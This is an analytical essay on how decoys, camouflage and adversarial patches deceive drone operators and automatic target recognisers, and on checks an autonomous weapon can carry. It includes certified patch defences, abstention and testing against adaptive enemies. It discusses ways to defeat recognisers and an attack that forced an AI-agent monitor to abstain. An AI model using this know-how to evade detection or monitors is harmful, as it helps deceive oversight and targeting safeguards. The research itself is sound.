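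### Thirteen tanks or ninety-three

During NATO's air campaign against Serbia in 1999, Serbian forces in Kosovo put out decoys to attract bombs. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes looking for tanks there from an A-10, an American ground-attack jet. Serbian air defences kept him above 10,000 feet (about 3 kilometres), where he searched by eye and with binoculars that magnified 20 times. He says it is difficult to tell a decoy from a real vehicle at that height.

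The pilots often didn't try to tell decoys from real targets. They struck whatever they found, and if the target disappeared when the bomb hit, it had probably been a decoy. Haun defends this, arguing that weapons were plentiful and targets were rare. The number of decoys hit therefore doesn't show how many the pilots believed to be real.

Even the number of real tanks hit is in dispute.

| Who counted | Tanks |
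|---|---|
| US military leaders, in the last days of the war | half of about 300 destroyed |
| NATO's commander, soon afterwards | 110 |
| US Air Force working draft, August 1999 | 14 destroyed |
| NATO's review, September 1999 | 93 hit, 26 of them destroyed |
| Commander of the Serbian forces | 13 |

For its review, NATO sent 35 experts to 429 locations. According to The Independent, they examined 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, confirmed 26 destroyed vehicles on site and found several sources for another 67 hits. Of the remaining claims, 19 were duplicates, 60 could not be confirmed and nine were strikes on decoys. Excluding the duplicates, about 6 per cent of the claimed strikes hit decoys, or 43 per cent if all the unconfirmed ones did too.

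Newsweek obtained the working draft in 2000 and called it a suppressed report. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* repeats the draft's figures of 14 tanks, 18 armoured carriers and 20 artillery pieces, against official claims of about 120, 220 and 450. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* replied that the document was only a draft, based on data from July 1999. In a letter in the same magazine, a critic wrote that NATO's reviewers had a case for only 77 tanks and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeat hits as separate kills.

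Some of the gap may come from definitions, since NATO's 26 destroyed vehicles could include self-propelled guns. The Serbs also had time to tow wrecks away, so an empty field doesn't prove that a pilot bombed a decoy. Haun visited six of his own strike sites in 2010, and witnesses confirmed his reports wherever he had seen the target clearly. But unexploded bombs kept him away from many of the decoy sites. These counts can't show how often decoys fooled pilots.

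Better cameras would have helped. In Afghanistan in 2004, Haun flew at a similar height with a targeting pod that often let him tell a man from a woman by their walk. Cheap attack drones don't carry a comparable camera.

### A plywood jet at Kanatove

On 26 January 2026 a Russian BM-35 attack drone hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield, about 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* points out that the drone's own video shows drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape.

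Rubicon, the Russian unit that flew the drone, published the video and acknowledged that the target was a mock-up. According to SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026), the unit said Ukraine used the mock-up to train technicians. An online analyst instead identified it as a plywood decoy made by Apate, a Ukrainian volunteer group. Rubicon had a reason to prefer its own version, because hitting a training aid is less embarrassing than hitting a decoy.

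Rubicon's post shows what the unit knew after the strike, but neither report says what the operators knew before impact. They may have believed the jet was real until somebody studied the recording, or they may have noticed the drooping wings and continued the attack.

Continuing the attack could have been sensible. If a drone costs $50,000 and a jet $20 million (invented prices), the attack is worthwhile on money alone when the chance that the jet is real is above 1 in 400. A one-way drone that has flown 200 kilometres will not return, so declining the target saves nothing unless another is within reach. The strike shows that a drone with a video link can still hit a decoy, but it is weaker evidence that the decoy fooled anyone.

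An American exercise in Germany in early 2025 provides clearer evidence of deception. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025) describes how a US Army brigade put radio transmitters next to inflatable guns. The opposing force picked up the signals, sent a drone or a scout to confirm that guns were there, and fired at the decoys three times. The brigade's radars then traced the shells back to the guns that had fired them. Because firing risked revealing their own guns, the opponents probably believed the decoys were real. The account comes from the brigade's commander, who did not say how often the opponents looked at a decoy and held fire.

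### Looking for mortars with a drone

Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, asked 23 Czech military students to find six objects between 180 and 360 metres away. Two were decoy mortars, one made from a plastic tube and the other from logs. The rest included real mortars and a vehicle under a net. The students searched first with the naked eye, then with tools in an order they chose, with up to three minutes for each.

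| Tool | Targets found | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked eye | 92% | 5 | 3 |
| Combined optical and thermal device | 88% | 6 | 6 |
| Binoculars | 78% | 9 | 13 |
| Thermal scope | 70% | 12 | 18 |
| Small drone with camera | 65% | 15 | 20 |

The drone came last on every measure. This suggests that watching video may be less effective than observing in person, but the study was a small pilot carried out on one clear winter day. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. If all 23 students had looked for all six objects by drone, a 65 per cent success rate would mean 48 misses, not the 20 reported. The conclusions rank the thermal scope among the most effective tools, although it came second to last in the table.

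The study also treats a decoy that students overlooked as well concealed, but a decoy works only if it attracts attention. The relevant measure for a weapon is how often students mistook the log mortar for a real one, and the published results don't separate that mistake from the others.

### When the machine has already answered

The operator of a supervised weapon usually sees video in which the software has already drawn a box around the object and labelled it. If the label is wrong, automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies) could lead the operator to accept it.

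Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

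In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed 67.3 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. In both experiments, those who reversed their answers had been less confident initially.

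This was a memory test. The participants had no particular military training and never learned whether the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say the test does not resemble real military procedures. But the participants did have to do one part of an operator's job, deciding about something unclear when a machine sounds sure.

Soldiers in training did much better on a task where they could check the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated an experiment from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. The new study tested 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. Everyone had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system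 or a human analyst and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials in which the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or machine, had been thoroughly tested, and an army will presumably tell its soldiers the same about any recogniser it issues.

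Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably far too high, so it is weak evidence that wrongful vetoes are a bigger problem than excessive trust. They count people as following advice only if they switch their answer, yet the 516 cadet trials they analyse seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet, because the design would produce about that many easier rounds with AI advice in total. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and had the AI's agreement would be counted as rejecting its advice.

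The biggest difference between the two studies is whether participants could find the answer in the picture. The cadets could compare a wing with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory. An operator looking at a striped truck is in the cadets' position, but one looking at a good inflatable from 300 metres is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Both studies also asked people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. An operator loses that safeguard if the machine's box is already on the screen.

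*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests that people average their own judgement with the machine's. The machine's score is not a probability, but an operator may well treat it as one. In that case, an operator who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a truck is real, and sees a score of 0.87, would end up at about 64 per cent.

### The case for the software

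CSIS claims nearly the opposite. A key finding of its study of Ukraine is that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. CSIS argues that software doesn't tire and notices subtle differences that people miss. But in the same study, CSIS calls decoys one of the most pressing challenges for automatic recognition and says that inflatable tanks and false guns confuse both algorithms and operators. The study gives no results from a test in which people and software judged the same decoys. Much of its information comes from interviews with officials and with manufacturers that sell the software.

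The software often gets a better picture than the operator because its video comes straight from the camera. According to CSIS, many operators still watch analogue video with poor resolution, and delays can reach two or three seconds. Some drones also carry sensors that show more than an ordinary picture, such as the thermal camera on the Skydio X10D, an American reconnaissance drone, which can show whether a vehicle has run recently. A person looking at the same thermal image could also notice a cold engine, so that advantage comes mostly from the camera.

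*A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026) describes another such sensor. A hyperspectral camera divides light into many narrow bands, which helps it distinguish materials that look alike to the eye. On a flight over Memphis, the system flagged an inflatable tank as unusual, along with a canopy, drainage grates and traffic cones. The team chose the threshold for flagging objects by looking at the results. A real tank would probably be flagged too, so the result does not show that the system recognised the inflatable as a fake.

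The evidence on camouflage is mixed. *Evaluation techniques for modern military camouflage*, a literature review, says that AI has improved the detection of camouflaged objects. But the Dutch detector described earlier lost about 30 points of average precision when vehicles wore camouflage. *AI-Driven Adaptive Camouflage Pattern Generation for Helicopter Detection Evasion* tested generated camouflage on 751 digital images against three detectors, one trained on helicopters. It reports that helicopters became effectively undetectable in some scenes. The program could match each helicopter to its exact background, which real paint can't do once the helicopter moves.

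An older study, *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016), gave people and software the same task in war-game experiments. The enemy side attempted nine feints, or movements intended to mislead. The software identified four and the human staff three, so each missed more than half, and the difference is too small to favour either. The feints were troop movements and no forces were hidden, so the result is only weak evidence about dummies on video.

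### Different mistakes and shared ones

The software and the staff together caught seven of the nine feints if the software's four and the staff's three were all different, but the staff added nothing if their three were among the software's four. Similarly, an operator who is mediocre at spotting decoys can still be a useful check on a recogniser if their mistakes differ from the machine's.

Some tricks should separate the two, as this table of expectations (not measurements) shows.

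| Trick | Recogniser | Person with clear video |
|---|---|---|
| White stripes on a truck | may score it too low | sees a truck with stripes |
| Pattern computed to produce a false detection | may report a tank | sees a printed sheet |
| Good inflatable at long range | accepts the familiar outline | accepts the familiar outline |
| Dummy in an unlikely place | usually scores the object alone | may wonder why it is there |

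An odd surface pattern can make a network misidentify a truck, but people know that paint doesn't change what the object is. A good inflatable decoy fools both people and networks because it copies the proportions and large dark areas that both rely on.

Suppose the recogniser accepts 80 of 100 decoys. If the operator independently approves half of those 80, the weapon attacks 40. If the operator approves 90 per cent of those the machine has accepted, the weapon attacks 72.

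An ordinary test of the operator alone could hide this problem. Suppose the operator accepts 74 of the 100 decoys as real, including 72 of the 80 that fool the machine. A planner who treated the errors as independent would multiply 0.80 by 0.74 and expect 59 attacks on decoys, when there would be 72. The operator rejects only 8 of the 80 decoys that the machine accepts, or a tenth. In the earlier search example, rejecting a tenth raises the chance of hitting the real target from 22 to 24 per cent, whereas rejecting half raised it to 39 per cent.

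Automation bias can lead an operator to repeat the machine's errors, even if the operator would judge the video independently without the machine's label. Suppose the operator would reject 40 of the 80 decoys without seeing the label. If the label reverses 58.3 per cent of those rejections, the rate in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, another 23 decoys get through, for a total of 63. At the cadets' rate, only three or four would be added to the original 40.

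### What a few seconds of video leave

A person can also use knowledge that isn't in the picture. On 8 April 1999 a radar aircraft, which could detect moving vehicles but not who was in them, reported a convoy of 50 vehicles to Haun. He flew over and saw that the convoy was carrying refugees. A little later a Predator reconnaissance drone spotted armoured vehicles nearby, and he identified and attacked those instead.

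Other intelligence can mislead a person too. On 12 May, Haun found a long metal building near the village of Viti. Reports placed Serbian tanks in the village, tank tracks led to the building, and the day before a Predator drone had spotted vehicles entering a similar one elsewhere. He got permission to bomb it. The tanks had left a day earlier, and the couple who owned the building had moved in their tractor, car and 60 sheep. The couple were in the attached house when the first bomb hit, and escaped into the woods. Haun concludes that intelligence more than six hours old rarely led to a successful strike. In the German exercise, the false radio signals served as fake intelligence that shaped what the observers expected to see.

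A briefing can still help when the video is poor, because the operator receives it before the flight. CSIS describes an operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, who gets 15 to 20 pages on each target. If the briefing says that real jets never park on a certain apron, even a blurred picture of a jet there should raise doubts.

Even when the video is bad, an operator who hit a dummy yesterday will be suspicious of the next launcher and look harder at it. But without time to investigate, the operator can act on that suspicion only by vetoing the attack, and some vetoes will spare real targets. Commanders may not want operators to veto attacks for this reason. Pilots over Kosovo bombed decoys even though they knew about them.

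Waiting for a closer look is the option an operator can lose most easily. Scientific American reports that observers may not recognise a modern decoy until they are within a few hundred yards. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers the last 300 metres in 7.5 seconds. If the video is delayed by two or three seconds, the operator has about five seconds to notice a flaw such as a drooping wing and call off the attack. CSIS also reports that Russian portable jammers protect valuable equipment out to about 200 or 300 metres, so the video may fail just as the useful details appear. A defender could put such a jammer next to a decoy, which would also make the decoy more convincing.

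Terminal lock-on forces an even earlier decision. One Ukrainian system that CSIS describes locks on from a kilometre away. At that distance, a truck is about six pixels long in the 640-pixel picture used in earlier examples, so the operator has to approve the target before a decoy's faults are visible. The operator can wait if the drone can circle outside the jamming with a zoom camera, or if a second drone goes in first for a closer look. Both options need fuel, a working link and a target that doesn't move.

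## What checks can a weapon carry when no one can be asked?

People can make many of an operator's decisions before an unsupervised weapon takes off, by choosing its target and limiting when and where it may attack. After launch, the weapon depends on tests that its designers programmed. Each of these checks can prevent some attacks on false targets, but nearly all also make the weapon miss some real ones.

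### Decisions made before launch

A person can confirm the target in advance. An analyst studies photographs of a particular truck or depot, and planners load its position and appearance into the weapon. With an hour and several sources, the analyst may notice signs of a decoy, such as a launcher that hasn't moved for a month or has no tracks leading to it. An operator with five seconds of video has little chance of noticing either. But the confirmation applies only to the moment the photograph was taken. The truck may drive away before the weapon arrives, and a dummy or a bus may take its place. The weapon also can attack only targets that someone has already found, which rules out most uses of a weapon that searches for targets.

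A short time window limits how far the situation can change. If a truck moves at speed v and the weapon arrives after time t, the truck may be anywhere within a distance vt, so the weapon has to search an area of

A = π(vt)²

Doubling the delay quadruples the area. The table applies this to the earlier search model, with 0.1 false targets per square kilometre and the poorer recogniser, which accepts 90 per cent of real targets and 80 per cent of false ones. The truck averages 20 kilometres per hour and is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.

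| Delay | Area to search | Chance of attacking the real truck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9 km² | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 35 km² | 30% |
| 20 minutes | 140 km² | 8% |

A time window can also protect civilians, for example if a curfew keeps a road empty until five in the morning. But a headwind or a detour of a few minutes can make the weapon miss the window and waste the whole flight.

Planners can limit where a weapon strikes by drawing a boundary on a map, and the weapon calculates whether a detected object lies inside it. One method is to draw a line from the object in any direction and count how often it crosses the boundary, with an odd number meaning that the object is inside. Planners also need a margin inside the boundary to allow for errors in the weapon's position. A 50-metre margin leaves 90 per cent of the area of a square 2 kilometres wide, but only 25 per cent of one 200 metres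 wide. The enemy can put decoys inside the boundary or park real trucks just outside it, and false satellite signals can shift where the weapon places the boundary on the ground, as in the village example.

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that a drone in a Swedish test had relied on a human-drawn map. The test took place in January over a snow-covered range. *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, says software from Scaleout flew on BAE Systems' ALMA drone. The software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and steered the drone to it, where the drone dropped explosives. People had set the mission's limits and started it, and a pilot with a working link stood by throughout but didn't intervene.

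Somebody could therefore have stopped the attack. The test shows that the software could complete the sequence, but not how safe the software would be with the link cut. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a trial at Karlskoga with a different drone and different target vehicles, which may have been another flight in the same demonstration. It reports that the drone located its targets to within 1 or 2 metres, but gives no count of wrong identifications and doesn't mention decoys.

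### Making the sensors agree

A weapon with a camera, a thermal imager and a radar can refuse to attack unless all three detect a truck in the same place. Suppose the software for each sensor accepts a real truck 90 per cent of the time and a false target 30 per cent of the time, and that the three make their errors independently. All three then accept the real truck 0.9³ = 73 per cent of the time and a false target 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of the time. A looser rule would require any two. With five false targets expected in the search area, these invented rates give:

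| Rule | Accepts real truck | Accepts false target | Attacks the real truck | Attacks a false target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 90% | 30% | 47% | 51% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 22% | 59% | 40% |
| All three | 73% | 3% | 68% | 8% |

The enemy can make the sensors err together by building better decoys. If one false target in five is a heated, full-size copy that carries a radar reflector and always fools all three sensors, the strict rule's success rate falls from 68 to 44 per cent. The rate for the camera alone falls from 47 to 36 per cent, so the two extra sensors add 8 percentage points instead of 21.

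Requiring all three sensors to agree also makes a real truck easier to hide, because the enemy has to defeat only one of them. An insulating cover that halves the thermal imager's chance of detecting the truck cuts the weapon's chance of accepting it from 73 to 36 per cent. Under the two-of-three rule, the same cover cuts that chance only from 97 to 89 per cent. A truck that has stood all night with its engine off may fail the three-sensor test even without a cover.

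### Watching for longer

A weapon that circles an object can check whether it has height, moves or emits hot exhaust. The top of a truck 3 metres high appears shifted 3 metres from its base when seen from 45 degrees off the vertical, and 3 metres the other way when seen from the opposite side. A picture painted on the ground shows no such shift, but a full-size dummy does.

Size offers another check. Scaleout's drone estimates its distance from an object by comparing the object's size in the picture with the known size of that type of vehicle. A weapon could also calculate the distance from its altitude and camera angle, and treat the object as a possible decoy if the two results differ. A dummy built at 80 per cent of full size would appear 25 per cent farther away than it was.

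Movement is better evidence that a truck is real, but most parked trucks don't move while a weapon is watching. If a truck drives off once an hour on average, a weapon that watches for five minutes has only an 8 per cent chance of seeing it move. A weapon with 30 minutes of fuel could watch only six objects for that long, and would be exposed to gunfire as it did so. The enemy can also fake movement by pulling a dummy along on a cable, or fake exhaust heat with a stove.

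Collecting more frames helps less against decoys than against random errors. Scaleout's drone reached a position accuracy of 1 or 2 metres by averaging its estimates over successive detections, giving more weight to confident ones. But a dummy that fools the network in one frame will probably fool it in the next. Scaleout's ranking of targets also appears to take the number of sightings into account. If so, a convincing dummy would rise in the ranking the longer it stayed in view.

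### Unfamiliar objects and familiar tricks

A weapon can refuse to attack out-of-distribution inputs, if its software can recognise them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) mentions two simple signs of doubt, a low top score and a low raw output behind that score. Many classifiers turn their raw outputs into shares that add up to 1:

share of a class = e^(its raw output) / sum of e^(raw output) over all classes

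Raw outputs of 6 for truck, 1 for tank and 1 for bus give "truck" a share of 0.99. Outputs of −1, −6 and −6 give the same share, because it depends only on the differences between the outputs. But the second object matches none of the classes well. A weapon that required a minimum raw output would reject it, while one that required a minimum share would accept both objects.

This check can stop a weapon from attacking an unfamiliar object that happens to get a high score. It offers little protection against a good decoy, which is built to look like an ordinary truck. A weapon with a strict rule might accept a plain green dummy and refuse a real truck beside it because white stripes make the truck unfamiliar.

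Developers can retrain the network on labelled pictures of striped trucks and dummies so that it can learn to recognise such tricks. Scaleout describes a system in which each unit trains the network on its own footage and shares only the resulting changes to the network. If one unit meets a new kind of camouflage, every other unit's drones can learn to recognise it without receiving the footage. Scaleout does not report how much this improves recognition.

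A network can only learn differences that appear in its training pictures. If a dummy and a truck look the same to the camera, labelling one of them "dummy" will make the network reject some real trucks too. A new decoy design may also look like nothing in the training pictures. When the Dutch team trained its detector on artificial camouflage, the detector regained less than half of the points it had lost to real camouflage.

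### A defence with a guarantee

Some defences look for a patch in the image and remove it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared such defences on 11 detectors and found that the one best at locating patches was not the best at restoring the detector's performance. An enemy who knows the defence can design a patch that gets past it.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks. Their defence guarantees the right answer on certain pictures whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is, provided it is no larger than a chosen size. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used this defence on pictures 128 pixels wide, to protect against a patch 20 pixels wide. They used 36 masks, each 38 pixels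 wide, in an overlapping grid. Neighbouring masks start at most 19 pixels apart, so at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is.

The defence then classifies the picture as follows:

1. It runs the network 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer, keeps it in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all these two-mask answers match the minority answer, it returns that answer.
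3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

The guarantee holds if, on the picture without a patch, the network gives the right answer under every possible pair of masks. When a patch is added, at least one first mask covers it completely and produces the right answer, so the 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second step, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces the right answer, which breaks the agreement. If the right answer is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch passes the second step and the defence returns the right answer, so it never reaches the third step with a wrong majority.

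Testers can check the condition on labelled pictures without computing any patches. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs to try, counting each mask paired with itself. The share of pictures that pass is the certified accuracy, and no patch within the size limit can lower the defence's accuracy below it.

Saxena and colleagues tested 2,000 pictures of German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent of each picture. These are the results for the larger of their two networks:

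| Training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 76.6% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| On masked pictures | 97.9% | 93.7% | 80.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

With normal training, the guarantee covered almost nothing. Masks over the centre hid the digits on speed-limit signs, so the network couldn't tell 30 from 80. Training on masked pictures forced it to use what was still visible. But masked training alone did not protect every network. When attacked without the defence, the smaller network scored 70.0 per cent after masked training and 76.1 per cent after normal training.

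The 85.7 per cent measures performance against one kind of digital patch, which the team designed to fool the undefended network. An enemy who designed a patch to fool the defence might reduce accuracy further, but could not push it below 60.0 per cent on these pictures without a larger patch.

The certificate also has a gap that matters in flight. Testers issue it for clean, labelled pictures, but a weapon doesn't know whether the picture in front of it already contains a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that earlier masking defences can never certify a picture whose patch has changed the network's answer. Their own defence, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these pictures. On clean pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, it was right 81.3 per cent of the time. They then attacked 500 pictures with patches of two sizes:

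| Patch, as share of picture | Right, no defence | Right, with MRCert | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14.6% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| 2% | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.8% |

A weapon that attacked only on a certified answer would pass up about three-quarters of the pictures with the larger patch. The certificate means that a patch did not cause the answer, but the answer can still be wrong if the network would have misclassified the object without a patch.

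These limits are tight for a vehicle. A truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers 17.5 square metres when seen from above. If the picture shows only the truck, a square about 65 centimetres wide covers 2.4 per cent of it. The 2-metre decals that Shrestha and colleagues tested would cover 23 per cent, and the guarantee does not extend to paint over the whole vehicle. Designers can allow for larger patches, but as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) notes, these need larger masks, which hide more of the truck.

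The defence is also slow. Scaleout's drone needs about 30 milliseconds to run its network once. At that speed, 36 runs one after another would take 1.1 seconds and all 666 would take 20 seconds. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 800 metres in 20 seconds. A faster computer or processing several masked pictures at once would shorten this. PatchCleanser and MRCert also classify whole pictures, while a weapon first has to find the object. Neither defence helps against a plywood truck, because it has no patch to mask.

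### Asking a second weapon

When no person can confirm a target, another weapon might be able to. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002), a US Air Force study, simulated eight munitions searching for fixed targets under three arrangements. In the first, each munition worked alone. In the second, a munition could attack a target that any of the others had reported. In the third, cooperative classification, the munitions had to make several passes over an object before any of them could attack it.

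In Dunkel's simulation, munitions that classified targets cooperatively killed fewer targets than munitions working alone when the false target attack rate (the product of z and α in the earlier model) was below 0.005 per square kilometre. They spent time rechecking objects and covered less ground. Above that rate, they killed more, because the munitions working alone increasingly attacked false targets. The recognisers in the earlier search example had rates of 0.01 and 0.08, both above 0.005, though the simulation differed from that example in many other ways.

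Munitions that shared targets without rechecking them did worse than munitions that did not cooperate. One munition's mistake could draw several others to the same false target. As false targets became more common, the best settings for sharing without rechecking eventually stopped the munitions from attacking anything.

The finding that cooperative classification reduced false attacks is more reliable than the exact crossover, because the reduction appeared in both sets of Dunkel's simulations, while the crossover comes from the second set. In the first set, cooperation did not increase the number of kills. Dunkel thought the scoring formula was sending too many munitions to the same target, so he changed it and repeated a limited set of scenarios.

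Dunkel assumed that every message reached every munition, which a jammer could prevent. Two drones a few hundred metres apart need much weaker signals than a drone and an operator 50 kilometres apart, so jamming them is harder, but their transmissions can reveal where they are. Planners have to decide in advance what a drone should do if no answer comes. Jamming removes the check if the drone attacks anyway, and protects the target if it aborts.

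A second look from another angle may expose a flat or poorly made dummy. But if both drones carry the same network, a good dummy will probably fool both, as Jacques's example of shared errors suggests. Dunkel's rule also allowed one munition to make the repeated passes itself. A weapon could therefore get part of the benefit without communicating, but it would use more fuel and time.

### Aborting when unsure

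Designers can also program the weapon to abstain, or abort the attack, when the evidence is doubtful. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) studies classifiers that face people who manipulate their own data to get a better result. It shows that a decision-maker who abstains optimally never does worse than one who can't abstain, since never abstaining remains an option. But the result assumes that the decision-maker correctly anticipates the manipulation, and a weapon's designers, who fix its rule before launch, may not know how the enemy will try to deceive it.

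Abstention is also less useful when nobody can take over the doubtful cases. In many systems, a person examines whatever the software can't decide. If a weapon without a link checks an object once and flies on, abstaining has the same effect as raising the confidence threshold, with the same trade-off between false attacks and missed targets. It is more useful than a higher threshold only if the weapon can treat a doubtful object differently from a rejected one, for instance by returning from another direction.

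An enemy can exploit abstention by making real targets look doubtful. To draw an attack, a decoy has to pass every check the weapon requires, but a real truck can escape by failing one. If the enemy has a chance q of making the truck fail each of n checks, and the checks are independent, the chance of an abort is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 30 per cent, a weapon with one check aborts 30 per cent of the time and a weapon with four aborts 76 per cent of the time. A torn net, a cold blanket over the engine or a misplaced radar reflector might be enough to cause an abort, so the enemy doesn't need a pattern computed to produce a particular answer.

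Some guaranteed defences have this weakness too. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, developed one that guarantees a warning about a harmful patch but does not recover the right answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can make this type of defence raise the alarm every time. If the weapon aborted at each alarm, an army could protect a truck by putting a patch on it that always triggered the alarm.

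*ConfGuard* (2026) measured a similar attack on a monitor for AI agents that plan industrial maintenance. An attacker who could alter the sensor data made the monitor abstain on 96 per cent of queries. The attack was easy to notice because staff received far more alerts than usual. The figure doesn't apply to weapons, because altering a few readings inside a computer is easier than changing a truck's appearance from every direction. An attack on a drone without a link might also be harder to notice, since the drone can't report that it has aborted.

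An unnecessary abort is still much better for people near the target than a wrong attack, provided the weapon has somewhere safe to come down. But the army that launched it loses a drone with each abort, and the enemy may recover that drone intact and take it apart. If most flights end this way, commanders will be tempted to loosen the rule, and an enemy who has kept decoys in reserve could then use them.

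## Can a weapon be tested against an enemy who adapts?

Developers normally test a recogniser on labelled pictures that they kept out of training, and report the percentage it classifies correctly. That figure predicts performance in the field only if the weapon meets the same mix of objects there. The enemy controls much of that mix, and can change it after watching the weapon or taking a captured one apart.

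### A good average with one bad row

Suppose the 1,000 test pictures fall into four groups, with these invented results.

| Pictures | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Cost to the enemy per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicles and scenery | 900 | 891 | 99% | – |
| Trucks under netting | 50 | 43 | 86% | $500 |
| Heated dummy trucks | 30 | 15 | 50% | $10,000 |
| Plywood dummies of a new design | 20 | 1 | 5% | $1,000 |
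| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | |

The plywood dummies barely affect the average, because they make up only 2 per cent of the pictures. An enemy who discovers the weakness can put out hundreds of them. Planners therefore need to know the worst error over the tricks that the enemy can afford:

worst error = largest e(t) among all tricks t with cost(t) ≤ budget

Here e(t) is the share of attempts in which trick t fools the recogniser. For an enemy who can spend $1,000 per dummy, the highest error rate in the table is 95 per cent. Reducing the average error rate may not change that figure. If developers removed every error on ordinary vehicles and scenery, total accuracy would rise to 95.9 per cent, but the plywood dummies would fool the recogniser as often as before.

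The earlier search model shows the effect of this. A planner might take "95 per cent accurate" to mean the weapon accepts 95 per cent of real targets and 5 per cent of false ones. With five false targets expected in the area, the weapon should then attack the real target 84 per cent of the time. If the false targets are all plywood dummies of the new design, it does so only 20 per cent of the time.

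### Marines under a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, describes such a failure in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days with a group of US Marines, training a detector to recognise people. On the seventh day they put the robot carrying the detector in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to start about 300 metres away and touch the robot without being detected.

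All eight Marines evaded the detector. Two somersaulted, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The detector had learned from footage of people walking. Testing it on footage held back from the first six days could have produced an excellent score, because that footage would also have shown people walking. The Marines succeeded after only a week with the system and without access to the network's internal numbers.

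The story is poorly documented. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official, who was relying on memory. The account doesn't give the detector's threshold or false alarm rate, or describe a control run in which a Marine walked normally up to the robot that day. It is good evidence that people can quickly find simple tricks to fool a narrowly trained detector, but little evidence of how a current recogniser trained on millions of battlefield images would perform.

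### What a run of failed tricks proves

Testers can measure how often one particular trick works. Suppose a dummy fools the recogniser with probability s, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it fails in all of n trials is

(1 − s)ⁿ

Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of s that would make such a run of failures less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where (1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − s) = −3.0, and for small s, ln(1 − s) is close to −s. The result is

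s < 3/n

If a dummy fails to fool the weapon 30 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 10 per cent, and after 300 straight failures it is probably below 1 per cent. This holds only if the trials are independent. A hundred passes over one dummy on one sunny morning may amount to little more than a single trial. To tell whether the trick or the weather caused an error, testers also need ordinary runs for comparison, like the size-matched controls in patch experiments.

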